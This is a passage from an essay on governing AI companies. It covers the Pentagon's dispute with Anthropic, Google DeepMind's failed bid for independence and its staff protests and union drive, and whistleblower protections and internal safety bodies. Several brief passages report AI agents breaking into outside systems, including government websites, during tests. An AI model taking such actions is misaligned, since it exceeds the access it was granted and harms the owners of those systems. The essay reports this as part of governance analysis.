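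The limits could also grow. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals judges there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael said the day after Anthropic's listing that weapons developers make up much of the Pentagon's supply chain, so a product they are not allowed to use for weapons is a risk to that chain.

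These arguments are persuasive about who should command the military, and Amodei accepted that point in his public statement. They justify the Pentagon in refusing Anthropic's terms and buying from someone else, which Judge Lin also said it was free to do. A supplier that declines a sale does not control a military operation if a competitor will make the sale instead, and Hegseth had said there were many other suppliers.

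The argument is much stronger when there is no substitute. Michael treated Anthropic's Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding and repairing software weaknesses, as a special case for national security. If only one company could supply something the country needed to defend itself, that company's refusal really would restrict an elected government. A law that secured the supply, paid the company fairly and let it appeal to a court would then be reasonable, even if the company objected.

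### General law or pressure on one company

Some of the government's measures look like ordinary oversight or purchasing, while others went well beyond that. The "any lawful use" clause applied to all of the Pentagon's AI suppliers, and any customer may set its own terms. Cancelling a contract with a supplier that rejected those terms was also ordinary.

The designation that the appeals court upheld is harder to judge. Congress passed the law, Hegseth signed a written finding, and independent judges reviewed it. If the ruling stands, the designation was lawful. But a law that covers any supplier able to influence its own product covers almost every technology company, so officials can choose which ones to punish and use a general rule to pressure a single company.

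Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors had no legal basis. Trump also threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out. As with Columbia and Harvard, the government announced the penalty before it had prepared its reasons. Michael's memo is dated 2 March, three days after Trump and Hegseth announced their decision on social media. The government was trying to change one company's decision by threatening its other business. This did not amount to state capture, because Anthropic kept both limits. Other companies may still have concluded that refusing the government was risky.

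Anthropic's position has a democratic weakness too. Its two limits protect Americans only from surveillance that uses its own models, and only as long as its leaders keep those limits. The Pentagon can buy a competitor's model without the limits, and it has done so. A law on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would bind every agency and supplier, and voters could change it. Leicht wants Congress to legislate soon, before the executive branch settles these questions alone. He would also have civilian agencies and independent evaluators help oversee AI, so that the decisions do not rest only with intelligence officials whose reasons the public cannot see.

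## Google DeepMind: a research laboratory that sought independence from its owner

Google accepted the Pentagon terms that Anthropic refused, although hundreds of its employees objected. Some of the opposition came from Google DeepMind, its London-based AI laboratory. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 and ran it somewhat like a university institute, hiring many academics and publishing in scientific journals. Its work on protein structures later earned Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a Nobel prize. But DeepMind has belonged to Google since 2014, with no trust or foundation between the researchers and the owner. Its leaders tried to negotiate independence, and its staff have tried to influence what Google does with their work through petitions, resignations and, most recently, a union.

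### What the founders asked for

Google reportedly paid about £400 million for DeepMind. Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's biography of him. Mallaby interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to CFR, the think tank where Mallaby works, so the biography probably reflects Hassabis's own view of events.

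The founders set conditions, and according to TIME, Google promised that the military would never use DeepMind's technology and that nobody would use it for surveillance. Google also agreed to an ethics board. The Economist's magazine 1843 reported in 2019 that a signed agreement would give this board control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built. DeepMind declined to name the board's members, so outsiders could not tell whether it was independent of Google or had decided anything.

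Ben & Jerry's obtained more protection than DeepMind did when Unilever bought it, because its independent directors had defined powers from the start. DeepMind's founders had a promise about a technology that did not yet exist, while Google still owned the company and could appoint its directors.

The founders spent years seeking stronger independence from Google. One idea was to adopt a legal structure that nonprofit groups use, according to a May 2021 Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). They thought a single corporation should not control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching. In Britain, nonprofits often register as companies limited by guarantee, which have no shareholders. If such a company is a charity, its directors are trustees who must serve its stated purpose. With this structure,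 trustees could have refused a military contract, and Google could not have replaced them simply because it disagreed.

In April 2021 Hassabis told staff on a video call that the talks on independence were over. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. This fell far short of what the founders had wanted, because Google's managers would be judging their own company's plans.

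### Google's reasons for keeping control

Google has not publicly explained why it refused, but it probably had commercial reasons. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and a subsidiary of Alphabet, Google's parent company, wrote off a £1.1 billion loan to it that year. Trustees could have taken the results of that spending elsewhere or withheld them from Google's products. Alphabet's directors also owe a duty to its shareholders, but this is probably not the whole explanation. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of the votes, so no other shareholder could have removed the directors for accepting a compromise.

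DeepMind's founders had little to bargain with. They had sold their shares, they needed Google's computers, and no competitor had publicly offered to hire the whole laboratory, as Microsoft offered to hire OpenAI's staff in 2023.

Google can make a good case for integration. Training leading models takes enormous computing power, and a company with two separate AI laboratories has to divide its machines and researchers between them. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group, in April 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google DeepMind describes the result as a "single, focused team". The protein research also shows that a commercial owner can pay for basic science that brings no quick return. *Book review* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic raised enough money as independent companies, but with difficulty. Both also came to rely on large technology companies for money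 and computing power, so their independence was incomplete.

By 2026 Google controlled the laboratory more directly. In August, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over as a senior vice president reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Kavukcuoglu told staff that the mission to benefit humanity had not changed, and that his main task was to deliver the plans for Gemini, Google's family of AI models.

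Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left at the same time with several colleagues to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation. He told The New York Times that the company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. Dean has gained a freedom that DeepMind's founders could not negotiate, but he still depends on Google, which will invest in the new company and supply its computing power.

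### Project Maven and the weapons pledge

Google's staff had more success in 2018, when they objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 employees, just under 5% of Alphabet's workforce at the time, signed a letter against it, and some resigned. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract, which ended in March 2019.

Google also published AI principles that month, promising not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. But it said it would still help armed forces with tasks such as cybersecurity and training. In October 2018 it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the new principles.

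The staff had won a concession that covered much more than one contract. But the pledge was company policy, so the managers who had written it could delete it. Employees had no right to vote on changes to it, and no trustee or court had a duty to enforce it.

### How Google dropped the pledge

In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. Google dismissed 28 employees in 2024 after protests against the contract (The National, *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military*, 2026). Google has maintained that Nimbus was not intended for sensitive weapons or intelligence work (IBTimes UK, *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*).

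In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the laboratory, signed a letter asking their leaders to end military customers' access to its technology and create a new body to prevent such use in future. TIME reported that a senior manager assured staff in June that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance. Signers told the magazine that by August they had received no meaningful response to their demands.

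Google removed the weapons and surveillance pledge from its principles in February 2025. Hassabis, who had asked for a ban on military use when he sold DeepMind, wrote the public explanation with James Manyika, a Google senior vice president. They argued that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies sharing democratic values should work with governments to protect people and support national security. The revised principles commit Google to human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but no longer rule out any category of weapon.

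The argument is serious because authoritarian governments will use AI in their armed forces whatever Google does, and an elected government has a better claim than a company's staff to decide how to defend its citizens. But it is less clear why Google had to drop every specific limit, since a company can help defend a democracy while still refusing to build weapons that choose their own targets.

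### The Pentagon contract of 2026

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". IBTimes UK reports that the contract limits mass surveillance inside the United States and the use of weapons that pick their own targets without adequate human control. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned in October, told the BBC that Google seemed to have little ability to see how the Pentagon uses the models and no right to veto those uses.

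More than 600 employees signed an open letter against the deal, according to Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise*. That was about 0.3% of Alphabet's roughly 190,000 staff, though many of those staff do not work on AI. Google signed the deal despite this letter and a separate one in February, in which Google and OpenAI employees supported Anthropic's two limits.

Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety at DeepMind for more than two years, resigned in June. He wrote that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign such a deal, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who used AI to manage electricity grids, left in October. HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* reports that she used sick leave and holiday to stop working after the deal was announced, and later concluded that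 petitions were not enough and that staff should have gone on strike.

Google told the BBC that it follows a consistent process for reviewing public sector contracts, and that employees can raise concerns safely through dedicated channels (Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*). Such channels let managers hear objections but do not oblige them to act. The one visible effect of the resignations was on employment contracts. Liguori published hers, which barred her from criticising DeepMind for life, and the company is now looking to amend such clauses, Ariella Steinhorn reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026).

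### Why 2018 turned out differently

The share of staff who protested does not explain why Google gave way in 2018. About one in twenty Alphabet employees signed the Maven letter, and about the same share of DeepMind's staff signed the 2024 letter.

Google could abandon Maven by letting a contract reportedly worth about $9 million expire. Refusing the Pentagon in April 2026 could have cost far more, because the government had just tried to cut Anthropic off from its military customers for insisting on limits. Seven AI companies, including Google, agreed to the Pentagon's terms, according to Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026). Google's managers could reasonably expect a competitor to take any work they turned down.

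The work had also changed. Maven needed engineers to adapt Google's tools to drone footage, so the people asked to do that could refuse. The Pentagon now uses models from the same Gemini family that Google sells to everyone. A researcher who improves the model's reasoning improves it for the military too, without joining a military project, so refusing to contribute would mean refusing to work on Google's main AI product.

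Staff still have some power, because Google needs them. Several top researchers, including a co-leader of Gemini, had left for competitors by August 2026. Some people inside the company told Axios that low morale was one reason the Gemini 3.5 Pro model was months behind schedule. But OpenAI's staff presented management with a single demand in 2023, and people who leave one at a time, for different reasons, do not. Google's protesters are also asking the company to give up business, which OpenAI's staff did not ask for.

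### The union drive in London

In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind voted by 98% to ask Google to recognise their union. The CWU and another union, Unite, wanted to represent the laboratory's London staff, then about 1,000 people. The vote shows strong support among union members but does not measure support across the whole workforce, because general employees did not vote (Fortune, 2026). The union did not publish how many members voted.

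The organisers want Google to restore the weapons pledge, create an independent ethics body and let employees refuse projects on moral grounds. They also want Google to stop the US Department of Defense and the Israeli military from using its AI. One employee told The National that staff might hold a "research strike" and stop improving Gemini if Google ignored them.

Google refused to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through Acas, a public conciliation service. British rules gave the two sides 20 working days for talks, which they could agree to extend. If talks failed, the unions could ask the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent public body, to order recognition, as Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) explains.

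By 1 December, the London staff numbered about 1,200 and expected a ballot soon. Steinhorn reports that the unions will win the right to negotiate for all of them if more people vote yes than no. The organisers hope more than half of the staff will vote, which would make it harder for Google to dismiss the result as the opinion of a few activists.

Even a clear victory might not give staff a say over military work. In a statement quoted in Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, Google described the request it had declined as one to bargain "on pay, hours and holiday". According to Steinhorn, management now argues that the law limits negotiations to such matters and does not cover which contracts employees work on. British law allows an employer to discuss more but does not require it. A strike might not help either, because the law protects strikes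 that mainly concern employment matters, such as pay or the allocation of work. A strike for the right to refuse certain tasks might qualify, but one to end a contract with Israel probably would not.

Legal rights have already won a concession from Google that persuasion did not. In November 2026 Google gave another union, Prospect, access to its offices to recruit members, saying it did so to comply with new legislation (ITPro's *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*). The agreement covers about 7,000 employees in Britain but not those at DeepMind, who are expected to get a separate arrangement (UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees*).

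There are good reasons not to give the union a veto over defence contracts. The London staff make up less than 1% of Alphabet's workforce, and American voters did not choose them to decide which tools the US military may use. Their demand for a personal right to refuse work is easier to defend, because it would let someone withdraw from a project without stopping Google from doing it. But it would do more to protect a researcher asked to build a targeting system than one who improves Gemini and objects to some of its customers. An independent ethics body could examine the contracts, but it would need members Google could not replace at will, which is close to what DeepMind's founders failed to obtain.

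## Protecting staff who object: dismissal rules, whistleblower law and internal safety bodies

DeepMind's London staff want the right to refuse work on moral grounds. Researchers at most American AI companies lack even basic job security, because a California employer can ordinarily dismiss people without giving a reason. An AI researcher who objects to a release has weaker protection than a tenured professor, who can offend the university's president and keep the job. Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish people for reporting certain dangers or wrongdoing. Companies also have internal safety bodies, though their members may be easy to replace.

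### OpenAI's departures and exit agreements in 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said publicly that his colleagues had struggled to get enough computing power. Nobody outside management could enforce the promise, and the team had no budget of its own. By October, according to *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024), almost half of OpenAI's safety researchers had left since the change of board.

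Leaving could also put an employee's money at risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher who resigned in 2024 with nearly $2 million in vested equity, meaning shares he had already earned. To be sure of keeping it, he had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. He refused, and OpenAI backed down only after journalists reported on the agreements.

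In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not protect them, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. A California Assembly analysis of SB 1047, a then-pending AI safety bill, quotes their view that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were not enough to overcome companies' financial incentives. The most unusual of those structures, OpenAI's, had failed in November 2023.

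Since January 2026, California law has forbidden contracts that stop safety staff from reporting catastrophic risks to the authorities, and OpenAI's Foundation now has a safety committee that can halt a release. But objecting is still risky. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her opposing a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that coworkers deciding whether to speak up cannot tell either.

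In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that his post went viral and that Dario Amodei soon afterwards called for the industry to slow down. Amodei may have had other reasons, because AI companies were also disclosing that their systems had broken into outside computers during tests.

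### A safety body modelled on an independent agency

Caputo, a legal researcher at Oxford, proposes giving safety staff some of the protection that Congress gave the leaders of independent government agencies. His main example is the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. A president who controlled interest rates could cut them before every election. To prevent this, the bank's seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can remove them only for cause, and the bank funds itself with interest from the securities it owns. One governor's term ends every two years, so a president can normally replace only two in a four-year term.

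OpenAI's arrangements in 2024 had none of these features. A Preparedness Team tested new models for dangerous abilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to take a case to management and the board. Management then chose what to do, and the board could overrule it. But the chief executive appointed the advisory group after consulting the board, and its membership rotated every year. The group could dismiss a danger the testers had found and recommend doing nothing, so the board's check on the chief executive depended on information from the chief executive's own appointees.

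Caputo's changes are fairly modest, and a company could adopt them one at a time. At Northlight, the imaginary AI company, they might work like this:

1. The chief executive proposes members of the safety body, and the board must approve each one. Under the Hannover principle, safety researchers would also take part in the search for candidates.
2. Members serve fixed terms that end in different years. Caputo criticises yearly rotation because members have no time to build up knowledge, but he doesn't suggest a length. With five members on five-year terms, a new chief executive would have to wait three years to replace a majority.
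3. The company can dismiss a member only for a stated cause, such as misconduct. Opposing a release is not a cause.
4. A separate fund, which does not depend on the company's growth, pays for the body's work.
5. The body sends its findings straight to the board.

The fund would not remove every financial pressure, since AI companies also pay staff in shares. If a member owned $4 million of Northlight shares and a delayed release would cut the price by 10%, voting for the delay would cost that member $400,000. Northlight could pay members a fixed salary and require them to sell their shares when they join, which is practical once the shares trade publicly.

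A contractual promise not to dismiss someone is also weaker than it sounds. If Northlight broke its promise, a court would usually award the dismissed member money and would rarely order the company to keep employing them. A rich company might willingly pay that to get rid of a critic. A charter rule requiring the mission guardian's consent to a dismissal would be harder to get around by paying compensation.

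Who approves a safety body's members matters most. The trust's directors could approve them at Anthropic, and the Foundation's safety committee could do so at OpenAI. Board approval would add little at SpaceX, where Elon Musk is chief executive and his shares elect most of the directors. Caputo accepts that a safety body needs an authority above it that can stand up to the chief executive, and that even this may not be enough.

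He also concedes that the body would slow decisions and use resources that could go into beneficial products. It could also be wrong, for example by opposing the release of a model that would speed up medical research. But under his design it would only advise, and management and the board could overrule it. That makes it a smaller risk than the self-perpetuating boards that Fried and Reiter criticise, but also a weaker safeguard.

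### The Supreme Court and removal protection

The government model lost much of its legal basis on 29 June 2026, in a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Its five commissioners served seven-year terms, and the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit his administration's priorities, and Slaughter sued.

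In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six Supreme Court justices sided with the president and overruled a 1935 decision that had limited presidents' power to dismiss FTC commissioners. They reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who answers to the voters. Officials who use that power must answer to the president, they argued, and can do so only if the president is free to dismiss them.

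The ruling has an exception for the Federal Reserve. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the court left in place an order preventing Trump from removing Lisa Cook, one of its governors. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that lifting the order would reduce her protection to "little more than at-will employment", according to Ballotpedia. The court did not finally decide whether Trump had cause to remove her. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the majority relied on the central bank's distinct history. The three dissenters in *Slaughter* asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should escape the rule.

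None of this stops a company from protecting its safety staff. The ruling rests on the president's constitutional powers, which a company's chief executive does not have. The democratic argument does not apply to companies either, since voters do not elect their chief executives. Caputo had already argued in 2024, as courts were turning against independent agencies, that a president and an agency are both supposed to serve the public, whereas an AI company's profit motive can conflict with the public good.

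The court's majority observed that officials who escape the president's supervision often become more dependent on Congress. Likewise, members of a safety body who no longer fear the chief executive may become dependent on the directors who approve them, so the board needs to be independent.

The ruling matters more for outside regulation. McDonnell and Rozenshtein discussed a federal charter for AI developers that a regulator could revoke. If Congress created a commission to run such a scheme today, the president could probably dismiss its members at will and use that power to pressure a particular company. Members of a company's internal safety body can now have stronger protection from dismissal than most federal regulators.

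The Congressional Research Service lists ways for Congress to restrain an agency without limiting dismissals, such as requiring more than a simple majority for certain decisions. Companies could adopt such a rule. If five of Northlight's seven directors had to agree before the company released a model over its safety body's objection, three directors with doubts could stop the release, even if the chief executive had replaced half of the safety body.

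### The safety bodies companies have

No major AI company has adopted the whole design. Their bodies differ mainly in whom they answer to and whether they can stop anything.

| Company | Body | Answers to | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and security committee | The Foundation | Can halt a release |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group (as of 2024) | The chief executive | Recommends measures |
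| Anthropic | Safety and risk committee | The board, most of which the trust elects | Acts through the board |
| Google DeepMind | Ethics review board (announced in 2021) | Google's management | Reviews research and its uses |
| Microsoft | Aether committee (as of 2023) | Company leadership | Advises |
| Meta | Oversight Board (as of 2023) | A separate trust | Makes binding decisions on Facebook and Instagram posts, not on AI releases |

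OpenAI's committee has the clearest formal power, but cases in which it visibly used that power are hard to find. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and three days later it said it would not release its newest one, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. OpenAI's AI agents had probed or broken into outside systems, including government websites. Lau and colleagues attribute both decisions to the company and do not mention the committee. The committee may have pressed for them, but management also had its own reasons, since Altman had publicly promised to match Anthropic's commitment to slow down.

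On 29 September The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had earlier dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. If the report is right, the company had the information it needed, but the people who received it had a reason to ignore it. Caputo described this weakness two years before, and it is a good argument for letting safety staff report directly to a committee outside management.

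Earlier ethics bodies have a mixed record. In their 2023 paper *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier credit a DeepMind review committee with a key role in the release of AlphaFold, the company's protein structure system. Google closed an external advisory council a week after announcing it, because of protests over some of its members. In 2022 Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting its ethics board. The board had no right to be heard before the company decided, though its members had enough standing to embarrass the company, and nine of the eleven resigned.

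Schuett and colleagues suggest that an ethics board could also act as a contact point for whistleblowers. If a manager threatened to dismiss an engineer who had found a serious flaw, the engineer could go to the ethics board, which could take the case to the directors' risk committee or help the engineer find a lawyer. Sensitive technical details would stay within the company. Schuett and colleagues call the idea promising but warn that it "could easily make things worse". Confiding in an ethics board would be dangerous if it answered to the engineer's own managers.

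On 29 September, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with Trump at the White House. It commits participating companies to dedicated oversight teams, external auditors and an independent committee to review the findings. The independence of these bodies will depend on who appoints and dismisses their members.

### What the law lets staff report

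Three sets of rules matter most, of which the American federal one is still only a bill.

| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | People who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors, former staff and job applicants | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
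| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's AI transparency law | Breaches of many EU laws, including the AI Act | Breaches of federal law involving AI, security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger to the public |
| To whom | California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate | The company's own channel, a public authority or, in some cases, the public | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a manager or a colleague with power to act |
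| Remedy | Court orders against retaliation, legal costs and other remedies under state law | Interim relief and compensation under national law | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal costs |

California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, protects only a narrow group of staff (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). At Northlight, a tester who checks whether models can escape human control would qualify. A researcher who trains the models and notices the same problem probably would not, and would have to rely on an older state law that protects reports of legal violations. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, says late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards critics had wanted.

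The danger must also be a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons such as biological or nuclear ones, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. This definition would exclude a tester's fear that a chatbot was harming vulnerable teenagers one at a time, and most likely the OpenAI executive's concerns about child safety.

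The law is fairly strong for the employees it covers. They need only show that their report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. This eases the problem of proof that Sayidali and colleagues describe. A judge can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend that order. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, also credits the law with protecting internal reports and making companies tell staff their rights.

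Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. A director accused in a report does not receive it. This gives directors information that the chief executive has not filtered. At OpenAI, the chair of the safety committee should see the reports too, because the chair receives the same information as the company's directors. Anthropic's trustees are not directors, so the law does not require the company to share the reports with them.

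The EU's rules cover more people. Its 2019 directive forbids retaliation against workers who report breaches of EU law, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. If an employer harms someone who has made a report, the employer must prove that the report was not the reason. People may go to the press if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger, or if the authorities fail to act in time. But a report generally has to concern a breach of law, so a danger that the AI Act does not address may not qualify. The directive also does little for staff in San Francisco or for DeepMind's researchers in London, though British law protects workers who disclose a danger to health or safety.

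The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced with support from both parties in May 2025, would fill the largest gap by protecting employees who report a danger even if it is neither illegal nor catastrophic. Employees would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could take the case to a federal jury if the department had not decided within 180 days. A researcher on $400,000 a year who spent 18 months out of work could recover $1.2 million in back pay, twice the lost salary, plus interest and damages. No contract could waive these rights or force the dispute into private arbitration.

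The bill would have solved only part of Kokotajlo's problem. It would stop a company from taking back a former employee's shares over a report to a regulator or to Congress, but neither it nor SB 53 protects warnings to journalists or the public. The bill also does not offer whistleblowers a share of any fine, as the US markets regulator does for people who report securities fraud.

Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the AI whistleblower bill was still pending in November, after Grassley tried in late September to pass it without a full debate. He and Democratic senator Chris Coons have also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, could weaken existing protections. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that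 the act, as introduced in July, would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. The act's Democratic author is now reworking it to override only state laws that are less strict, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### Reporting to the state about the state

All of these laws rest on the assumption that the danger comes from the company and that public officials will help, so they are useful against a captured board. If Northlight's directors ignored its testers, a tester could go to California's attorney general, who can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each breach of the company's own safety framework. New York's attorney general is also inviting AI workers to submit confidential complaints, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*.

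The same laws do almost nothing when the pressure comes from a government, because they limit how employers may treat their staff but don't restrict what officials may do to employers. SB 53 excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The EU's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A Northlight engineer who believed that the Pentagon was using the company's model recklessly but lawfully would therefore have little protection under either law.

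Reports can also reach the officials they are about. California's attorney general may pass them to the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. Under the federal bill, a dismissed whistleblower would begin with the Department of Labor, whose head the president can dismiss. If the NSA asked a company to stop a line of cryptography research, and a researcher thought the request left the public exposed, a complaint to a federal authority might end up with the NSA.

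Divided government is a partial answer. The federal bill would protect reports to any member of Congress, including the president's opponents, and California's elected attorney general does not answer to Washington. Either could publicise improper pressure or start an investigation. But the researcher's report would still have to be about something the law covers. An official who threatens to cancel a contract unless the company drops an embarrassing study may have broken no AI law and created no danger to public safety.

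## What carries over from universities to firms, and what does not

Researchers at an AI company do much the same work as researchers at a university, and many of them have done both. But a company sells what its researchers make, keeps much of it secret and pays them partly in shares. Some university arrangements still work despite these differences, while others depend on conditions that a company cannot reproduce.

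### How the two settings differ

| Feature | University | AI company | What follows for researchers' say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of money | Mostly public grants, fees and endowments | Investors and customers | Funders can press either one, but for different things |
| Ownership | Nobody may take the surplus | Shareholders expect a profit | Researchers' votes compete with investors' rights |
| Secrecy | Researchers publish their results | The company hides its models and many of its methods | Outside experts cannot check the insiders' judgment |
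| Speed | Decisions can take a year | A release decision may take days | The company must settle its rules in advance |
| Who bears the harm | Mainly other researchers and funders | Anyone the product affects | Researchers' agreement does not make a release acceptable |
| Staff's financial stake | A salary | Shares that may outweigh many years' salary | Voters may profit from the decision |
| Ease of leaving | Hard for tenured professors | Easy for sought-after researchers | Critics tend to leave rather than fight |
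| Legal protection | Tenure, and in Germany a constitutional right | Narrow whistleblower laws | The company has to write its own guarantees |

A firm can sometimes resist the state better than a university can. Columbia gave way because one government supplied much of its research money, whereas Anthropic lost its defence contracts and kept growing because it had many other customers. But an AI company is more exposed to its investors and to the few firms that supply its computing power.

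Speed is less of an obstacle than it seems, because a company can decide who chooses and removes its office-holders long before a crisis. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) warns that even government agencies may be too slow to make rules for AI, and the professor in the Hannover case waited about seven years for a ruling, but only an objection to a particular release needs an answer within days.

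Being able to leave easily helps individuals more than it helps the institution. The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality often go first, and protest from within weakens. Many of OpenAI's safety researchers left after the 2023 crisis, which made it easier for those who disagreed with them to prevail.

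### Polanyi's case for self-governing science

The best-known argument for letting scientists run their own affairs comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) compares science to a group of people assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle. He argues that they will finish fastest if they work in sight of one another, so that whenever someone fits a piece, the others see what has become possible. Giving each helper a separate pile fails because few pieces in any pile fit together, and putting one person in charge fails because the group then works no better than that person could alone. Scientists follow one another's work in a similar way when they read published results and choose their next problem without orders from above.

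Scientists also have to keep out bad work. Nobody can judge all of science, but a chemist can usually judge the physics closest to chemistry, and a physicist the neighbouring parts of astronomy. These overlaps connect all fields, so scientists develop shared standards for awarding posts, grants and space in journals. Polanyi describes the authority behind these standards as lying "between scientists, not above them".

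Part of Polanyi's evidence is a failed attempt at planning. In 1945 the committee that funded British universities asked the Royal Society, the national academy of sciences, to list neglected subjects. Polanyi helped write the chemistry list and thought it vague and trivial, and the universities largely ignored the exercise. Manchester, meanwhile, had filled its physics chair four times by picking the most eminent candidate it could attract, and its physics research had moved from spectroscopy to radioactivity, X-ray crystallography and cosmic rays without a plan. The Max Planck Society also chooses people before topics.

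This argument depends on publication. Colleagues inside a company can see one another's pieces of the puzzle, so the argument supports letting them choose many of their own problems and review each other's work. Scientists elsewhere cannot see the pieces or tell whether the insiders have lowered their standards. When a company's safety team approves a model, the public has to trust a judgment that few independent experts have been able to repeat. Polanyi himself left research in industrial and government laboratories out of his argument. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, takes Polanyi's warnings about economic influence on science seriously but thinks his main conclusions should be more moderate.

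### Inquiry and release

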